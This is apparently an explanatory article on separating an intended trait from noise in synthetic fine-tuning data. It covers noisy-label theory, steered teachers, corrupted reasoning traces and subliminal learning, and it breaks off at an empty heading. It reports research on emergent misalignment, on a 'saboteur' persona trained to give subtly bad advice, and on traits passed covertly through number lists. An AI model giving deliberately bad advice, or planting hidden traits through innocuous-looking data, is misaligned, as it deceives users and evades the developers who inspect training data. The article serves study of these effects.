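# Can fine-tuning separate an intended behaviour change from noise in synthetic data?

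## Synthetic fine-tuning data, traits and corruption

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on examples of the behaviour a developer wants. Writing thousands of examples by hand is slow, so developers often have another language model write them, and the result is called synthetic data. For example, to make an assistant that answers sarcastically, a developer might push a model toward sarcasm, ask it ten thousand ordinary questions and keep the answers. Most of the answers would be sarcastic and readable, but some would not. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) includes an answer from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, after a push of this kind. Asked whether vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the model began in capitals and went on to produce strings such as "clearly-not-at-all-utterly-stunningly-exhaustively-guaranteed".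 Other answers in such datasets are repetitive, empty, or convincingly sarcastic but false.

The teacher is the model that writes the data, and the student is the model that trains on it. The base model is the student before this training, and it may already be a chat assistant. The target trait is the change that the developer wants and that the answers show consistently, which here is sarcasm. Corruption is unwanted content that follows no common pattern across examples, such as a stray token in one answer and a wrong date in another. If nearly all the sarcastic answers slipped into capital letters, the capitals would be a consistent side effect rather than corruption, because they would be unwanted but appear across many examples, as the sarcasm does.

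Developers can restrain fine-tuning by stopping it early, penalising large weights, confining the update to a few directions, dropping examples the model predicts badly, or keeping the model close to the base model. The question is whether any of these methods lets the model learn the trait without the corruption.

### What the training minimises

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt x and a response y of n tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it takes the probability that the model gave to that token, given everything before it, and computes

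loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The training loss is next-token cross-entropy, computed only on the response. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) masks the system prompt and the user's turns, and *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) averages the loss over completion tokens.

Loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.001 have losses of 0.105, 0.693 and 6.908 nats, respectively. A response made of those three tokens has a mean loss of 2.57 nats, and the least likely token accounts for 90% of it.

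A trait can leave a much fainter trace in the data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a model that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. Without that instruction, the same model had a loss of 0.727 nats per token on the sequences. Restoring the instruction lowered the loss by 0.141 nats per token, which was the trait's whole effect on those numbers, whereas a single improbable stray token has a loss of seven nats. Number sequences are an extreme case because they never mention cats, and sarcasm leaves much clearer traces in the wording.

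Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another: KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. Cross-entropy on a teacher's data equals the teacher's own entropy plus KL(teacher‖student). Training the student changes only the KL term, which reaches zero when the student matches the teacher. A student with enough capacity, data and training time would therefore garble text exactly as often as the teacher does. The loss does not distinguish sarcasm from gibberish, so separating them requires changing the data, changing the loss, or stopping training before the loss reaches its minimum.

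KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the base model gives a plain word probability 0.9 and a sarcastic word 0.1 at some position, and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5, then KL(fine-tuned‖base) is 0.51 nats and KL(base‖fine-tuned) is 0.37. The ratio between the two can be larger for rare tokens. If fine-tuning raises a stray token from 0.0001 to 0.01, and one ordinary word holds the rest of the probability, KL(fine-tuned‖base) is 0.036 nats and KL(base‖fine-tuned) is only 0.009, because the base model almost never picks the stray token. A KL penalty adds a multiple of one of these quantities to the loss. In either direction, the shift toward sarcasm adds far more than the stray token does, which suggests that the penalty can weaken a trait.

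Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains an addition to it, a product BA in which B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the LoRA rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update has 16.8 million trainable parameters and a rank-8 update has 65,536, about 0.4% as many. The change to that matrix's output stays within the same r directions for every input. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore treats the rank limit as regularisation, a restraint on how the model can fit its data. Blank and colleagues use rank 8, Domingues and colleagues use 32, and Maiya and colleagues use 64. Their scaling constants and learning rates also differ, so comparing two papers seldom isolates the effect of rank.

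A model draws each token at random from its probabilities. The sampling temperature T changes these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling, so T = 1 leaves them unchanged. Suppose a stray token has probability 0.01 at every step. At T = 1, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one stray token. At T = 0.5, the token's probability falls to about 0.0001 and the chance for the whole answer falls to 2%. A low temperature can therefore hide corruption that remains in the weights. Domingues and colleagues expose such corruption by sampling ten answers to each free-form prompt at temperature 1.0.

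### How developers make trait data

The simplest teacher is a model with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Blank and colleagues use a few sentences like "You love cats". Maiya and colleagues give the teacher a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic and remorseful ones. Text from a prompted teacher is usually fluent, and its typical fault is overacting. A judge model compared prompted answers with answers from models trained on the persona, and rated the trained models more coherent in 89% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 93% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but in only 57% for Gemma 3 4B. Such overacting recurs across answers, so much of it would count as a consistent side effect in training data.

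Steering is the main source of garbled text. A steering vector v is a direction in the model's internal activations. Developers often compute it by taking the average activations on examples that show the trait and subtracting the average on examples that do not. During generation, they add the vector to the teacher's activations h, giving h + λv, where λ sets the strength. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two sizes of the OLMo-2 model toward four unwanted behaviours, including sycophancy, at ten strengths. Stronger steering went with more of the target behaviour and less coherence. It also tended to make the answers more alike. Repetition shared by many answers is not corruption in the strict sense, because a student can learn it as a pattern.

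The usable range of strengths depends heavily on the model. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) found that Llama models often collapsed into repetition or empty output at the higher strengths on a scale from 1 to 4, while Gemma models stayed stable at 100. Morgulis and Hewitt choose the largest strength at which the teacher still writes numbers as asked, then discard every completion that contains anything else. This filter works because a list of numbers is easy to check, but there is no similar rule for checking a sarcastic paragraph.

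Steering also produces fluent but wrong answers. Blank and colleagues found that a model steered too strongly named the target animal even when asked for its least favourite. They therefore added such questions to the test and reported only steering strengths at which the model named the target animal in fewer than 10% of its answers to them. Because these errors share a pattern, a student trained on them could learn to ignore the question. A student also takes other things from a steered teacher, including the steering vector itself.

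The remaining method is to fine-tune the teacher on the trait before it generates data. Blank and colleagues did this with 400 question-and-answer pairs about a favourite animal. After nine epochs (passes through the data), this teacher's students named the cat as their favourite animal 19.2% of the time, less often than the prompted teacher's students. Maiya and colleagues had the persona-trained model write 10,000 reflections on itself, and added 2,000 conversations between two copies of it. This text is fluent, and its errors are made-up facts. For example, a Llama model with a relaxed persona, asked for an encyclopaedia-style biography of itself, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

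Such an error is corruption only if the developer doesn't want it. One of the eleven personas is a saboteur that gives subtly bad advice, and its training set contains many deliberately wrong answers that demonstrate this trait. After training on it, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%.

### Measuring trait strength and coherence

Trait strength is how often, or how strongly, the fine-tuned model shows the trait on new prompts. To measure a favourite animal, Blank and colleagues ask 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word" and count how often the answer is the target. Morgulis and Hewitt also plant whole sentences, which the student seldom says outright, so they measure the probability the student gives to the sentence. This probability can rise before any sampled answer changes. For traits of manner, which have to be judged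 by reading the answers, Maiya and colleagues train a classifier to tell the eleven personas apart, and Deshpande and colleagues have a judge model grade each answer from 1 to 5.

Coherence is whether an answer is fluent, on topic and makes sense. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the usual judge prompt, which assigns 0 to text that is not valid English, 50 to rambling and 100 to an answer that shows clear understanding of the question. Under this prompt, a completely incorrect answer can still score 100. The score detects garbling and repetition but does not detect false statements, so corruption by wrong answers needs a separate test of accuracy.

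Gupta and colleagues average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, instead of using the single score the judge writes. If the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 80, 0.3 to 70 and 0.1 to 20, the final score is 71. In research on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, researchers commonly count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

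Results can depend on these cut-offs. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that one judge gave only ten distinct alignment scores across 2,100 answers, and that more than four fifths of the answers scored 20 or 30, just below or exactly at the cut-off. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with other judges and other rules for ties, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) moved the alignment cut-off from 20 to 40 on fixed scores, and the measured effect of training grew from −1.6 to −6.7 percentage points. Coherence cut-offs also differ between papers. *Persona Dosing* (2026) compares steering methods at settings where mean coherence is at least 75, which lets individual garbled answers pass.

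Combining trait and coherence in one score causes a more serious problem. Domingues and colleagues divide the number of coherent answers that show a behaviour by the number of coherent answers. This keeps gibberish from counting as misbehaviour, but it also hides how much gibberish the model produced. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences and generated 1,200 answers. The judge rated 918 of them coherent and 54 of those misaligned, which gives the published rate of 5.88%. That rate excludes the 282 incoherent answers, almost a quarter of the total. Over all 1,200 answers, the rate is 4.5%.

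Dividing by all answers has the opposite fault, since it can make a model look less misaligned when it has only become less coherent. Nadaf steered a model toward misalignment with increasing strength. One step past the usable range, the share of coherent answers dropped from 98% to about 5%, and the share that were both coherent and misaligned dropped from 45% to about 5%. But 87% of the answers that were still coherent were misaligned.

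The same confusion can make a method for reducing corruption look better or worse than it is. Suppose an ordinary fine-tuned model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are coherent and 420 of those are sarcastic. With a constraint on training, 950 are coherent and 475 of those are sarcastic. The sarcasm rate among coherent answers falls from 60% to 50%, while the share of all answers that are both coherent and sarcastic rises from 42% to 47.5%. We can't tell from either rate whether the trait weakened, because the constraint changed which answers pass the coherence filter. If the most sarcastic answers are also the most likely to be garbled, the filter removes them from the ordinary model's results but keeps them in the constrained model's. The remedy is to score the trait on every answer where the judge can still assess it, and to report coherence and both rates alongside that score.

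### When a method is selective

A method is selective if it removes a larger fraction of the corruption than of the trait. The yardstick is unregularised fine-tuning, meaning the same data and training without the method. Write T for trait strength and C for the rate of corruption on new prompts. Then

trait kept = (T with the method − T of the base model) / (T unregularised − T of the base model)

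and the share of corruption kept is the same expression with C in place of T. The method is selective when the share of corruption kept is the smaller of the two. Invented figures for the sarcastic assistant show the difference:

| Model | Sarcastic answers | Garbled answers | Trait kept | Corruption kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 1% | – | – |
| Unregularised fine-tuning | 85% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
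| Method A | 69% | 6% | 80% | 25% |
| Method B | 45% | 11% | 50% | 50% |

Method B nearly halves the garbling, and a developer who looked only at coherence would welcome it. It has undone half of everything.

Percentages can still mislead, because the same change in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the scale on which a model's raw outputs act, moves some rates more than others. If the unregularised model's movement away from the base model is halved in log-odds for both sarcasm and garbling, sarcasm falls to 35% and garbling to 5%. The model then keeps 38% of the trait but only 20% of the corruption, so a uniform weakening looks selective. Domingues and colleagues meet a related problem when they compare behaviours with different starting rates, and they rescale each change by how far the rate could have moved. A stricter test of selectivity compares the method with a plain fine-tune stopped early,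 at the point where it shows the same trait strength. If the method garbles less than that model, it has done more than reduce the overall effect of training.

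## When a trait can be told apart from corruption

A method can favour a trait over corruption only if something sets the two apart. Researchers studying noisy labels have worked out what that difference must be for classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. In a typical case, careless annotators have labelled some of the cats in a photo collection as dogs.

### The condition for classifiers

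Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, describe the noise by the probability p(c′|c) that an example of class c carries the label c′. Class c is identifiable only if

p(c|c) > p(c′|c) for every other class c′

The correct label must be more common than any single wrong label, but it can be rarer than all the wrong labels together. With two classes, there is only one wrong label, so the noise must flip fewer than half the labels. With ten classes, evenly spread noise can make 60% of the labels wrong, because the correct label still gets 40% of the labels and each wrong label gets only about 6.7%.

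Random flips below this limit leave the best classifier unchanged. A classifier names one class per input, and it makes the fewest errors by naming the most probable one. Suppose the noise replaces each label with probability α, choosing evenly among the other K − 1 classes. If a class has probability p in clean data, its probability in noisy data is

q = (1 − α)p + α(1 − p)/(K − 1)

As long as α is below (K − 1)/K, a higher p gives a higher q. The noise pulls the probabilities closer together but keeps their order, so the most probable class stays the same. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) derives this limit, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) gives a limit of 99.9% for ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes.

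Uneven noise can leave the best classifiers unchanged. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls noise "class-preserving" if it does not change the most probable class for any input, and proves that this is the weakest condition under which clean and noisy data have the same best classifiers.

These theorems describe the best possible classifier, which training may not find. Hu and colleagues point out that large networks can fit any labels, even random ones, so a network can memorise the wrong labels unless something stops it. The theorems also assume that the noise is mild, and nobody can confirm that from the data. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that, in most problems where the noise rates are unknown, the noisy data does not determine the best classifier. Trait data has the same ambiguity. If 60% of the answers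 are sarcastic and 40% are plain, the plain ones might be the teacher's failures or part of a deliberate mixture, and only the developer knows which.

### Why the guarantee fails for generated text

A classifier trained on data with 20% wrong labels can still be right every time, because it outputs only the most probable class. A language model samples from the whole distribution, so if it fits the same data perfectly, it produces corrupted output 20% of the time at temperature 1.

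Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Transcendence*. If several experts each write an equal share of the data, a student with unlimited data and capacity learns the average of their output distributions. Its expected score is the average of theirs, so it cannot beat the best expert.

Lowering the sampling temperature works like a majority vote, so it removes scattered errors better than concentrated ones. Suppose the right token has probability 0.8 and each of twenty wrong tokens has 0.01. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales. The squares are 0.64 for the right token and 0.0001 for each wrong one, so the right token's share rises to 99.7%. If a single wrong token holds the whole 20%, its square is 0.04 and the right token's share is only 94.1%. The same amount of corruption therefore leaves almost twenty times as many errors when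 it is concentrated on one token.

Small error rates matter more in long answers because errors accumulate across tokens. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for a classifier that makes one decision per input, but at 1% per token, most long answers would contain an error. To keep 90% of 200-token answers free of errors, the rate per token has to stay below about 0.05%.

Open-ended text also has no single correct class. A sarcastic reply might begin in forty acceptable ways, each with probability 0.02, while one stray token that recurs across the dataset has probability 0.2. Good openings then hold 80% of the probability, but the stray token is still the most probable one. At temperature 0.5, its share rises from 20% to 71%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would produce it every time. The classifier's condition becomes much stricter for text because the stray token's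 probability is compared with that of each good continuation separately, not with their total.

Temperature also affects the trait. If a sarcastic word has a probability of 40% and a plain one 60%, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the sarcastic word's probability to 31%. If the sarcastic word starts at 80%, it rises to 94%. A low temperature can thus strengthen a trait that the student usually shows and weaken one that it shows less than half the time.

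### Low-temperature denoising in experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the majority-vote idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the moves in human games on Lichess, and trained each one only on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%. Most of the improvement came from large gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes blunders.

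The 1500 model did not outperform the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players make different mistakes, which cancel out, while stronger players have more weaknesses in common. The moves in the 1500 dataset were indeed less varied than those in the other two datasets, in positions that occurred often enough to compare.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran a test closer to ordinary fine-tuning. They created facts about fictional people and places and simulated 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right. Each expert replaced the remaining facts with random substitutes of the same type, such as a wrong country. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model from OpenAI, on ten million short paragraphs by these experts. The model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly with greedy decoding, but its accuracy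 stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1. Most statements in the data were false, but the true answer to each question was still more common than any single false one.

Models have more trouble separating correct answers from errors when the errors follow a rule. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were either random or all produced by a single false rule. At 86 million parameters with greedy decoding, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, while those trained with rule-based errors solved 35.5%.

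Krestnikov also measured the correct solution's share of the probability, counting every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A student that copied the data's frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. The measured share was 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the false rule. Real students can therefore favour the correct answer somewhat even without a lower temperature, but smaller models trained on the same data did not. The correct solution's share was also above 50% with the false rule, at 55.6%, when the rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution.

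Low temperatures can also cause looping, where a model repeats the same text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that open reasoning models often do this. Student models looped often even when their teachers rarely did, which points to errors in what the students had learned. Raising the temperature reduced the looping but did not fix those errors. Low-temperature decoding can therefore replace scattered garbling with repetition, so a coherence test should check for both.

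### Kinds of corruption

How well the data separates a trait from corruption depends on how the corruption is distributed. The table uses the sarcastic assistant as its example.

| Kind | Example | Can the data separate it from the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse | A different stray token in each bad answer | Yes, if good continuations stay likelier than each stray token |
| Repeated | The same stray token in many answers | Only while it stays rare; once common, it is a consistent side effect |
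| Prompt-dependent | Garbling that occurs mainly in answers about code | Only for prompts where good answers still dominate |
| Fluent but wrong | A false date in a readable answer | Yes, if the errors scatter and the student has other evidence of the truth |
| Correlated with trait strength | The most sarcastic answers are the most garbled | Only if the data also contains clean examples of strong sarcasm |

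Diverse garbling does little damage in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained GPT-2 models on web text mixed with random tokens. Making 5% of the data random raised the loss on clean text by 0.2%, and making 20% random raised it by about 1%. They explain this by assuming that clean text and noise never share a beginning, in which case learning to continue gibberish would not affect how the model continues ordinary prose.

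That assumption fails for fine-tuning data, where a garbled answer follows an ordinary question and its first stray token often follows ordinary words. The student therefore learns to start garbling in the contexts where users will see it. Only the text after the first few stray tokens resembles the separate noise that Ru and colleagues studied.

Repetition makes noise more harmful. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens inside documents until 55% of the tokens were noise, and trained each configuration with 20 random seeds. Drawing the noise from a smaller set of tokens made training diverge more often, meaning the loss rose and did not recover. Whether those tokens were common or rare in clean text made little difference. The result is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, because few fine-tuning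 datasets contain anything like 55% noise, and a diverging loss is a different failure from a student learning to repeat a stray token.

When corruption depends on the prompt, a dataset's overall error rate can be low even though most answers on one topic are corrupted. Suppose 5% of all answers are garbled, all of them answers to questions about code, which make up 8% of the prompts. Then 62.5% of the code answers are garbled. The class-preserving condition has to hold at every input, and here it fails for code prompts. To recover clean code answers, a method needs an assumption from outside those examples, such as that answers about code should be as readable as answers about history.

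Fluent errors raise a different difficulty, because a typical trait dataset includes each question only once, so no other answer contradicts a false date. In the experiment with fictional facts, each fact appeared many times, and the true version could outweigh the false ones. In a trait dataset, only the student's earlier training or similar questions elsewhere in the data can counter an error. The student is therefore more likely to absorb errors about obscure subjects than about familiar ones.

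When corruption rises with trait strength, filtering out corrupted examples removes more of the strong examples than the mild ones. Suppose a dataset has 500 mildly sarcastic answers, of which 10 are garbled, and 500 strongly sarcastic ones, of which 150 are garbled. Even a perfect filter leaves 490 mild answers and 350 strong ones, so the strong share falls from 50% to 42%. If every strong answer were garbled, no clean examples of strong sarcasm would remain after filtering, and the student would have to extrapolate from the mild ones. Steered teachers tend to produce this pattern because stronger steering also makes the text less coherent.

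### Flipped labels and typos in fine-tuning

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares several kinds of noise in one set of experiments. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion) to judge whether a review is positive, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples and tested every model on the same clean questions with greedy decoding.

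They added label noise by flipping the verdict on a review, replacing an answer with one from another question, or replacing a translation with an unrelated sentence. They added typos by changing single characters in about 10% of the input's words. The table gives accuracy for reviews, F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) for questions, and BLEU (similarity to a reference translation) for translation.

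| Model and task | Clean data | 20% wrong outputs | 30% wrong outputs | 40% wrong outputs | 40% with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, reviews | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2, reviews | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Llama-2, reviews | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| GPT-2, questions | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2, questions | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
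| Llama-2, questions | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| GPT-2, translation | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2, translation | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama-2, translation | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Qwen2's accuracy on reviews fell from 94.4% to 57.7% when 40% of the labels were wrong. In theory this need not happen, because with two classes and less than 50% noise the correct label is still the more likely one, and greedy decoding always picks the more likely label. In practice, a student model trained on limited data can fall far short of the best classifier well before the noise reaches 50%.

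The translation results fit the distinction between concentrated and scattered errors. A mislabelled review has only one possible wrong label, whereas similar English sentences are seldom paired with the same random French one. When 40% of the training translations were wrong, Qwen2 lost about 5% of its score and Llama-2 about 3%. Question answering fits less well, because its wrong answers were also scattered but Qwen2 lost 27% of its score.

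Some scores do not fall steadily as noise rises. Llama-2 was more accurate on reviews with 30% flipped labels than with none, and on questions it scored 52.2 at 30% noise but 73.9 at 40%. GPT-2 improved by more than eight points on questions when 40% of its examples contained typos. The researchers report task scores from extra random seeds only for Llama-2 on reviews at 40% noise, so chance may explain some of these jumps. Qwen2's decline on reviews is more convincing because it is large and grows with each increase in noise.

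The typos were only in the inputs, and the loss covered only the outputs, so the experiment measured the students' tolerance of messy prompts. Nothing trained them to write typos, so the small effect of typos does not show that students ignore garbled answers.

### Reasoning traces with corrupted content

Reasoning models write out their working, called a trace, before they answer. Training on another model's traces resembles training on trait data. The trait is the habit of reasoning at length, checking and backtracking, and the corruption is the mistakes in individual steps.

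In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from another model, then on altered versions of those traces. The table gives the average score on four mathematics benchmarks and how much of the gain from correct traces each version kept.

| Training traces | Average score | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.7 | – |
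| Correct traces | 66.3 | 100% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 67% |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2 | 78% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | 55% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | none |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | none |
| All steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5 | none |

The content of a trace's steps matters more than the raw scores suggest. Li and colleagues conclude that the trace's structure matters and the content of its steps has little effect, noting that training on wrong answers lowers the model's score by only 3.2 points. That drop, however, is a third of the model's total gain from training.

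The digit experiment closely follows the classifier's condition. If a replacement digit is equally likely to be any of the ten, randomising 70% of the digits leaves the right one in 37% of positions and each wrong one in 7%, so the right digit is still the most common. When all the digits are random, each appears in 10% of positions. The score collapses at this point, where the error rate reaches the 90% limit for ten classes. A student that learned the 70% data perfectly and sampled at temperature 1 would write a wrong digit in 63% of positions and could solve very little. The actual student solved 85.6% of the problems in MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks, so low-temperature decoding, incomplete learning or its earlier skill must have kept its score high.

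The student trained on shuffled traces began more than 92% of its responses with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Each trace had its steps in a different random order, but shuffling often put such words at the start, and the student learned that pattern.

Other experiments find that models can learn useful habits from wrong traces. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares training on 22,222 correct traces with training on 25,778 incorrect ones. The incorrect traces produced most of the improvement in mathematics that the correct ones did, and the pattern extended to science and coding. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on model-written traces with wrong final answers can improve a model more than training on correct human-written ones, and attributes this partly to how closely the model-written traces resemble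 the trained model's own output. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models trained from scratch on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct traces.

Discarding wrong traces can even hurt performance, although the filtered and unfiltered sets usually differ in other ways too. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while a model trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers scored 43.3%. But the filter removed more than half the data, including many of the long traces on hard problems, so the difference cannot be attributed to correctness alone.

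Content mattered much more in a small model that was still learning the skill. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems in 361 configurations that varied the type, location and proportion of errors. The share of problems solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 43.6% with clean traces to 13.8% with fully corrupted ones. Before fine-tuning, the model had solved 22.0% in a single attempt, so the corrupted traces left it worse even with two attempts. The 32-billion-parameter student could already solve 84.8% of MATH-500 before training, which may be why the content mattered little for it.

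Accuracy fell with every type of error Misra and colleagues introduced, but it fell more slowly when they inserted random numbers than when they made other errors, such as swapping multiplication and division. Correct working followed by a wrong answer reduced accuracy the most. The slower fall with random numbers fits the idea that scattered errors are harder to learn than errors with a pattern.

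Misra and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem several times and is rewarded for correct final answers. Average accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, within half a point of the models that had started from clean traces. An outside check on the answer made this separation possible. A developer training for sarcasm would need a comparable check that rewards sarcasm and penalises garbling.

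These experiments mostly measure final accuracy, which tells us more about whether the useful habit survives than about how often the student copies the mistakes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) directly measures how often students copy an unwanted feature that every training trace shares. The researchers trained models on traces that calculated every quantity in a problem, including those the answer did not need. On problems with 15 operations, the students wrote 2.5 unnecessary calculations per trace, and 40% of their traces had none, compared with 99.9% after standard training. When 10% of the training traces left out the unnecessary steps, about three quarters of the students' traces did too. Copying the data's proportions would have produced a much smaller shift, so a minority of clean examples can sometimes displace even a consistent side effect.

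## What a student learns from a steered teacher

A reader could find all the features discussed so far in the training text. A student can also learn things from its teacher that are not visible there, including the steering if the teacher was steered.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed anything that referred to owls. A student model fine-tuned on the lists then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. The researchers called this subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data with no meaningful connection to it. Blank and colleagues ran the experiment with cats on Qwen2.5-7B. The student named the cat 2.0% of the time before training and 67.7% afterwards, averaged over six runs.

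The effect depends on the teacher and the student sharing a base model. When Blank and colleagues gave the same lists to four other sizes of Qwen2.5, the change in the cat rate ranged from −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit for a skill. A Qwen teacher trained to count letters passed some of this ability to a Qwen student through answers to unrelated questions, but a student from the Nemotron family gained nothing. The lists must carry traces that only a near-copy of the teacher can use, because a coded reference to cats, such as a frequent 9 for their nine lives, could have worked on any model.

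### The teacher's vector and the student's vector

Blank and colleagues propose that the instruction to love cats acts on the teacher like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning gives the student a similar vector. Let h(s, x) be a model's activations when it has read system prompt s and user prompt x and is about to answer. Averaging over the training prompts x,

v_teacher = average of [h_base(trait prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

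v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

The teacher vector is the shift the instruction causes in the base model, and the student vector is the shift fine-tuning causes. Blank and colleagues compare the two vectors by cosine similarity, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. They average this similarity over the model's layers and track it during training.

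The similarity rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps for every trait. It stayed near 0.1 for control students, which were trained on lists from a teacher with a neutral prompt. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activations typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even the control students moved slightly toward the teacher vectors. One likely reason is that the vectors for different traits overlap, since Blank and colleagues computed them all on number prompts. After they subtracted the shared part, each student's vector still matched its own teacher's and was nearly unrelated to the other teachers' vectors.

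Two vectors can point the same way without either causing the behaviour, so Blank and colleagues also added and removed them.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the student vector to the base model | The base model shows the trait much more often |
| Reset the trained student to the base model's value along the student vector | More than half of the trait disappears |
| Steer the base model with the teacher vector while it writes the lists, with no trait prompt | Students trained on the lists acquire the trait |
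| Remove the teacher vector from the prompted teacher while it writes the lists | Students acquire almost none of the trait |

The vector thus explains most, but not all, of the effect. The full paper's claim that a single vector "primarily" mediates subliminal learning fits these results better than the conference abstract's version, which omits "primarily".

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often the base model named the animal when steered with the teacher vector, and how often a trained student named it. The correlation between the two rates was 0.752. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Peacocks were an exception at first, because steering worked well but the student had not acquired the preference after two epochs. After ten epochs, the student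 had acquired it.

Morgulis and Hewitt found more direct evidence with teachers that they steered rather than prompted. The student's activations shifted most at about the layers where they had steered the teacher, and this shift moved when they steered different layers. Subtracting the steering vector from the teacher's activations generally pushed the student the opposite way. They also froze the base model and trained a single vector to predict the teacher's number lists. This vector closely matched the one they had used on the teacher, but the method didn't work when the teacher had been prompted.

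A student can also learn more than a single vector can express. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to unrelated instructions. The student explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the best single vector they could train directly on the task explained 39%. When they shifted every input by half a unit, the student explained 29% and the vector explained only 11%. Because this teacher was fine-tuned rather than steered, the result limits the single-vector account of subliminal learning more than it limits the account of steered teachers.

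### How a weak common signal adds up

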